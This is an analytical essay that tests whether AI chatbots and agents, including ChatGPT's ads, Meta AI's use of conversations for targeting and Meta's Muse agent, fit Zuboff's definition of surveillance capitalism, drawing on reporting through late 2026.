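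The cost of the largest models has since risen far beyond what universities can afford. In *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), Whittaker says only a handful of American and Chinese firms can create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish, and that they established themselves through surveillance. This is a fair description of Google and Meta, which in 2025 earned most of their income from advertising and spent about $91 billion and $72 billion respectively on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

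Advertising is now one of several important sources of money for AI. Microsoft, which invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, makes most of its money from software and cloud computing. Amazon, which invested $8 billion in Anthropic, opened its cloud business in 2006, long before it earned much from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic also raise money from investment funds and charge people and businesses to use their models. Even Meta no longer relies only on its advertising profits, and sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025.

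*Artificial Power*, from the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, makes a broader argument. It contends that a few dominant companies have shaped the whole field of AI, and that the field's preference for ever larger models benefits those who own the computers. That could be true whether a company makes its money from advertising, software or cloud computing. But then the argument is about concentrated economic power, which a ban on surveillance wouldn't do much to reduce.

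### Generative AI

Zuboff regards the new AI as part of the same business. The headline of her December 2025 interview in El País described AI as surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand". Her July 2026 essay, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), called for abolition of the companies' business practices and compared them with child labour and slavery. Its subtitle calls the industry's leaders "totalitarians-for-profit". Newspaper editors often write such titles, but this one seems inconsistent with her earlier insistence that instrumentarian power is not totalitarian.

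*Generative* models, which produce text, images or video, can't have made surveillance capitalism possible. In 2022, when ChatGPT appeared only on 30 November, Google earned $224 billion from advertising and Meta $114 billion, almost entirely without such models. The companies have since added them to their existing business. Meta lets advertisers generate new versions of their pictures, and estimated in 2024 that businesses using this tool got 7 per cent more conversions. Some of the difference may arise because businesses that try new tools early differ from those that don't.

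Doctorow explains the rush into AI differently, although he wasn't answering Zuboff. Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, reports that he thinks technology companies need to keep persuading investors that they are about to dominate another industry. Shares in a mature company typically cost 10 to 20 times its annual earnings per share, while shares in a growing technology company cost about twice as much. If a company earns $10 a share, investors might pay $150 for a share if they expect slow growth and $300 if they expect fast growth. Its managers, and the many engineers it pays partly in shares, therefore have good reason to keep investors expecting fast growth.

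This could explain why companies spend heavily on unprofitable AI products. It explains Meta's advertising models less well, because Meta reports immediate gains from them and would have reason to build them even if its share price never moved. Zuboff's theory fits those models better, but it explains less about a company that trains a model on public text and sells access to it. That model mostly predicts which word should come next, and the customer pays for the resulting text.

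Generative models may still enable a kind of surveillance that used to cost too much. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by giving language models comments from 520 Reddit users and asking them to infer facts such as each user's age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess agreed with human labellers about 85 per cent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human work. The labellers could also have been wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often GPT-4 was right. But the lower cost matters most to an advertiser, because no shoe company would pay someone to read everything a runner had written online.

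People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box. Google had to compare the searches of a woman with a sore knee with other people's to guess that she was over forty. A language model could work it out from one paragraph about her injury, her running and the year she left school. Dans (2026), in *Surveillance Capitalism Gets Personal*, suspects that technology companies are building personal assistants partly to restore finely targeted advertising.

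## Do AI chatbots and agents follow the same business model?

Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and someone who talks to Meta's free assistant on Instagram use similar technology, but the two companies make money from them differently. Zuboff's definition can be turned into five tests. A company fits it completely if it takes records of people's experience without their real consent, uses them for purposes beyond providing the service, predicts behaviour from them, sells the predictions to other businesses, and steers people's behaviour on behalf of those buyers. The table applies these tests to the three main ways of earning money from AI in late 2026.

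| Test | Subscriptions and developer access | Advertisements inside ChatGPT | Meta AI conversations used for advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes experience without real consent | Mostly no | Partly: people get notice and some choice | Largely yes: people get notice but can't opt out |
| Uses it beyond the service | Sometimes, to train models | Yes, to choose advertisements | Yes, to choose advertisements and posts |
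| Predicts people's behaviour | Not as a product | Yes | Yes |
| Sells the predictions | No | Indirectly, through clicks | Indirectly, through clicks and views |
| Steers people for the buyers | No | A little, through labelled advertisements | A little, through advertisements in the feed |

### When the user pays

OpenAI sells subscriptions to people and companies, and charges developers who build its models into their products. Anthropic relies on the same kinds of income. In February 2026 it announced that its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would have no influence on its answers, though it promised only to explain any change to this policy. In May, Aesop Academy (2026), an educational site, still described Anthropic as deliberately staying out of consumer advertising. The policy was also good publicity, since Anthropic had bought Super Bowl commercials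 that mocked chatbots with advertisements.

A subscription changes what a company gains by knowing its users. If a woman who asks a chatbot about her sore knee pays $20 a month, the company gets $20 whether or not it works out her age, and it loses money if answering her questions costs more than that. The company may want her conversations to improve its models, but it doesn't need to predict which shoes she will buy.

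Payment doesn't guarantee privacy, though. GM sold the driving records of customers who had paid for their cars. OpenAI also buys advertising for itself, and says it gives social networks and advertising platforms cookie numbers, IP addresses and scrambled email addresses so that they can recognise people it wants to reach. The Keyword reports that subscribers to the Plus and Enterprise plans are exempt from OpenAI's marketing cookies.

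### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. On 9 February 2026, the company began testing ads on American adults using ChatGPT's free version or Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The more expensive plans have no ads. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

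Suppose the woman tells ChatGPT that she runs three times a week, has $120 to spend and wants well-cushioned shoes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI's system then chooses an ad. Software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for matching ads. A language model processes the conversation and proposes candidate ads. The system checks each candidate's relevance, likely engagement and remaining budget, and an auction decides the placement and price. The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

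ChatGPT's advertising system always uses the current conversation to select advertisements. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of the person, and the advertisements they have clicked on or hidden. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes", so it makes predictions about people. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

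OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics. A user should therefore see no ads when she asks about her knee, but she may see one when she asks about shoes. OpenAI's rules don't clearly prevent the system from using what she said about her knee to choose that ad.

Chatbot conversations make it harder to separate contextual from targeted advertising. An advertisement chosen from the current chat alone is contextual, because it needs no record of what the user did before. But within five minutes, a woman shopping for shoes may have told ChatGPT her age, her budget and what she dislikes about her old pair. A ban on tracking people across websites wouldn't affect advertising based on those details.

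OpenAI handles consent better than the companies Zuboff had in mind. People can turn personalisation off, ask why they are seeing an advertisement, or delete the data used to choose it. They can also refuse advertisements without paying, if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. People who refuse still get a worse service, but the loss is visible and fairly small.

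ChatGPT advertisers see totals, such as views and clicks, but not the conversations. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now direct a campaign towards the clicks most likely to lead to a purchase, while still charging by the click. So advertisers buy clicks, as they do from Google, and OpenAI uses its predictions to decide which clicks they get.

### Eight months of changes

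In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisements fitted a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. It now says on its help page that it considers both relevance and advertisers' bids. An advertiser can therefore move ahead by bidding more, as in a Google auction.

The February announcement also promised safeguards against narrow targeting. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers could use "custom audiences", which in this industry usually means lists of people they want to reach. They could also install a pixel, code that reports what visitors do on the advertiser's own website, so OpenAI now receives the same kind of offsite data that Meta does.

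OpenAI also changed its privacy policy to let it exchange more data, such as device numbers, with its advertising partners unless people opt out. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* calls the change a departure from OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers, but adds that the new policy doesn't authorise sales. One of the advertising partners is Criteo, the retargeting company that expected publishers to suffer large losses without cookies.

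These changes support Zuboff's claim that the business itself pushes companies to collect more data. OpenAI had other income and published privacy principles, yet within eight months it had built many of the tools that Google and Meta use. Advertisers expect to know whether their money produced sales, and a company that can't tell them will struggle to compete for their budgets.

No one has shown that OpenAI has broken its most important promise, that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The advertisements run on separate software from the model that writes the answers, but the company still has an interest in answers that lead people to buy things. Google's founders warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers, and the search company they then founded came to be funded by advertising.

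### What the advertisements earn

On 31 August OpenAI said its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. That is less than $1 a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, whereas Meta earned about $55 for each daily user in 2025. The comparison favours Meta, because many ChatGPT users see no advertisements and OpenAI's advertising business was less than seven months old. OpenAI had reported total revenue at an annual rate of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so advertising can have been only a small part of its income.

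OpenAI's advertising revenue was also behind schedule. In April, the company said it expected $2.5 billion from advertisements in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Even if it had earned at the August rate since the test began, it would have needed nearly six times that rate for the rest of the year to reach that figure. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* suggests that OpenAI had more ad space than it had buyers for.

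MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies had been complaining about poor results days before the announcement. OpenAI cites better results, including an online shop whose sales from its advertisements were three times what it spent on them. But such figures include sales to people who would have bought anyway, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable to Meta's randomised experiment with its advertisers.

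### Google's AI answers

Advertising in AI answers was a smaller step for Google. In October 2024 it began showing ads to American phone users in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In May 2025 it said it would test ads in AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. Google chooses the ads based on both the person's question and the answer, so an answer about sore knees that mentions cushioning could bring up ads for shoes.

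Google told investors in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews were making money at about the same rate as other searches. If generated answers gave advertisers much better access to people, those searches should have earned more. Google's chatbot, Gemini, had no advertisements in December 2025, when a Google executive said the company had no current plans to add them.

### Meta's use of conversations

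Meta fits Zuboff's definition most closely. In October 2025, when more than a billion people a month were using its assistant, it announced that from 16 December it would use their conversations to choose the posts and advertisements they saw. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who talks to the assistant about hiking and might then see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta would then be using the conversation both to answer the user and to help another business sell boots.

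Meta told people that their conversations with its AI assistant would affect the ads they see, but TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that they couldn't opt out. They could adjust their advertising preferences or stop using the assistant. Nusca (2025), in *Meta to use users’ AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, reports that Meta left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. This suggests that privacy law can still affect what companies do.

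Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other subjects to show advertisements. This protects people from the worst uses, but these subjects are hard to separate from the rest of a conversation. If a user says that her knee hurts after running ten kilometres, Meta can't use the knee pain to show her advertisements under this policy, but it could presumably still record that she runs.

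Naidu (2025) found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a person, including messages that person sent them. If the woman's sister asks Meta's assistant what to buy a runner with bad knees, the woman has had no chance to consent. *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Meta's privacy policy lets the company use data from connected business Google accounts to target advertisements and train AI.

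Meta likens conversations with its assistant to the likes and posts it already used, and in this sense the business hasn't changed. The assistant supplies one more kind of data to an advertising system that already earned almost all of the company's income. Meta hasn't published how much the conversations add. PYMNTS's *Meta Builds Personal AI Around User Data* argues that more context leads to better targeting and more valuable advertising, which is plausible but untested.

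### Do personal agents revive targeted advertising?

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Dans suspects that agents such as Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet are meant to restore targeted advertising. He reasons that an agent connected to someone's email and calendar can learn what they plan to do. The evidence differs for each company.

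In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can read people's email, book their travel and pay for things. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined its internal instructions, which users can open, and found that every hour Muse updates its files on its users and on people they mention, including people who have never used it. The instructions tell it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to learn which reminders work, giving the example of a user who responds better to short ones after 10 p.m. Meta didn't dispute these findings.

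Muse's reminders look very much like Zuboff's economies of action, except that no outside business seems to be paying for them. Someone who wants to exercise more may be glad of a message at 10 p.m. Meta says that what Muse learns doesn't go to its advertising system. Muse does send Meta general lessons, such as when reminders are most persuasive, with names and other identifying details removed, and Meta uses them to improve the product.

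Muse still has to pay for itself. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that Muse has paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, but that Meta expects most people to stay on the free plan. Meta's record with WhatsApp somewhat supports Dans's suspicion. WhatsApp's founders had promised not to sell ads. Facebook bought the company in 2014, in 2016 began using WhatsApp data to improve its own advertising, and in 2025 put ads in the app.

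One good reason to think Muse could be different is that, according to TIME, Meta has said it plans to offer encryption later in 2026 that would prevent even Meta from reading the data. If it does and people turn it on, Meta would find it much harder to use their files for advertising. The option wasn't yet available in October.

Dans's explanation fits the other two less well. OpenAI now has an advertising business that could use what Dots learns, but it can also charge for the agent. Anthropic has no advertising business, so the hope of gaining subscribers and business customers is enough to explain Claude Duet.

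An agent could also make targeted advertising less useful. If the woman asks one to find her the best running shoes for $120, it may compare fifty pairs without her seeing any advertisements. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the IPA, the trade body for British advertising agencies, describes a shift from influencing people to influencing their agents. It cites a forecast that spending through agents will rise from $944 billion in 2026 to $3.35 trillion in 2030, though the forecast comes from companies that sell advertising services and research.

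The company that runs an AI agent could charge shops for a place on the agent's shortlist or take a commission on sales. A 2 per cent commission on a $120 pair of shoes would bring in $2.40. The company would be collecting rent for controlling access to customers more than selling predictions, but it would have a reason to recommend the shop that pays most. The American privacy group EPIC warns in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" wrongly suggests a duty to act in the user's interest. Estate agents usually have such a duty to their clients, and a law could give AI agents one.

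### An economy of intentions?

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge made a broader forecast in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024): companies used to compete for people's attention but will increasingly compete to learn, predict and influence what people intend to do. An assistant might notice that a user feels overworked and offer to book a film they had talked about, with the cinema paying for the suggestion. Businesses could bid for such intentions before people had fully formed them.

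The writer Doc Searls had used the same phrase for a much more hopeful idea. In his 2012 book *The Intention Economy*, customers announce what they want to buy, on their own terms, and sellers compete to provide it. Both versions could use the same technology, but they differ in whether the assistant works for the customer or the seller.

Chaudhary and Penn wrote before ChatGPT had advertisements, and relied mostly on what companies were saying and building. In 2023, OpenAI asked for data that expresses human intention, and Apple was giving app developers tools to predict what someone might do next. These examples show an interest in intentions, but an assistant has to work out what people want in order to help them.

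ChatGPT's advertisements are better evidence. OpenAI tells advertisers that people explain their goals and constraints to ChatGPT, and that it can show them an advertisement while they are deciding. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system interprets "multi-turn intent", meaning what someone wants as it becomes clear over several messages. OpenAI therefore sells advertisers access to people according to their intentions, as Chaudhary and Penn expected.

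So far, advertising on ChatGPT is a richer version of search advertising. In 1997, GoTo let advertisers bid on search terms, and a search for "running shoes" also expresses an intention. Advertisers on ChatGPT can't buy a list of people who plan to take up running, and the low ad revenue suggests that they don't yet value the longer conversations very highly.

The more worrying part of the theory is that companies will make money by using assistants to change people's intentions. The closest example is a test that OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, in which people who click on an advertisement can talk to a "Sponsored Agent", a chatbot that represents the business. Experiments have found that language models can change people's opinions, mostly by giving them a lot of information, and a shoe company's chatbot might do this very well. But people have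 to choose to talk to it, as they would to a salesman in a shop, and OpenAI has published no evidence of how much more they buy.

### Training data

AI companies also take human experience as raw material more directly, by training models on it. Suppose the woman writes a blog post about how she recovered from her knee injury. A company copies it along with billions of other pages, and its model later gives another runner similar advice. Nobody asked her permission or paid her, and the second runner may never visit her blog. This is quite close to the taking that Zuboff compares to the enclosure of the commons.

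Yet the company uses the post to build a general model, not to predict what the woman will do, and its customers pay for help with letters, programs and knee exercises. The model works by predicting what people tend to write next, but these customers want the text, whereas advertisers want to know about the person. The woman would still have a complaint about her rights as an author, or about who profits from common knowledge, even if the company recorded nothing about its users.

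Chat logs are closer to behavioural surplus because people write messages for one purpose and companies may use them for another. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default. In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats, with the setting already switched on. Zuboff exempts companies that collect data with permission and only to improve their products, so whether her concept covers this training depends largely on whether a setting that many people never notice counts as permission.

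A general model can also become part of a prediction product. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model predict how each would answer survey questions. The model matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. These participants had agreed to take part. A company that made such predictions from people's chat logs and sold them to advertisers would meet Zuboff's definition.

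### Has the old data economy absorbed AI?

In June 2024, the campaign group Privacy International predicted that advertising would fund consumer AI, as it had funded earlier internet services. *Generative AI won't take over the world, surveillance capitalism already has* argued that chatbots were useful but expensive to run, that subscriptions had not worked well for online news, and that Google and Meta couldn't give up ordinary consumers to sell only to businesses. Google began showing ads in AI answers four months later, and ChatGPT had them within two years.

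Privacy International was right about advertising but too doubtful about subscriptions, which earn OpenAI far more. The best argument against calling the whole industry surveillance capitalism is that most of the money OpenAI and Anthropic get from customers comes from people and companies that pay for the service and could stop. Zuboff's theory is about selling predictions to third parties, so it explains little about a programmer who pays Anthropic to fix her code.

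The best argument that chatbots do follow the model Zuboff describes is based more on who uses them than on where the revenue comes from. Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users don't pay, and neither do most users of Meta's and Google's assistants. These users increasingly see advertisements chosen by what they say in their chats. People who can afford $20 a month can avoid the advertisements in ChatGPT. If the other companies copy OpenAI, AI could end up with one business model for people who pay and another, much closer to Zuboff's, for everyone else.
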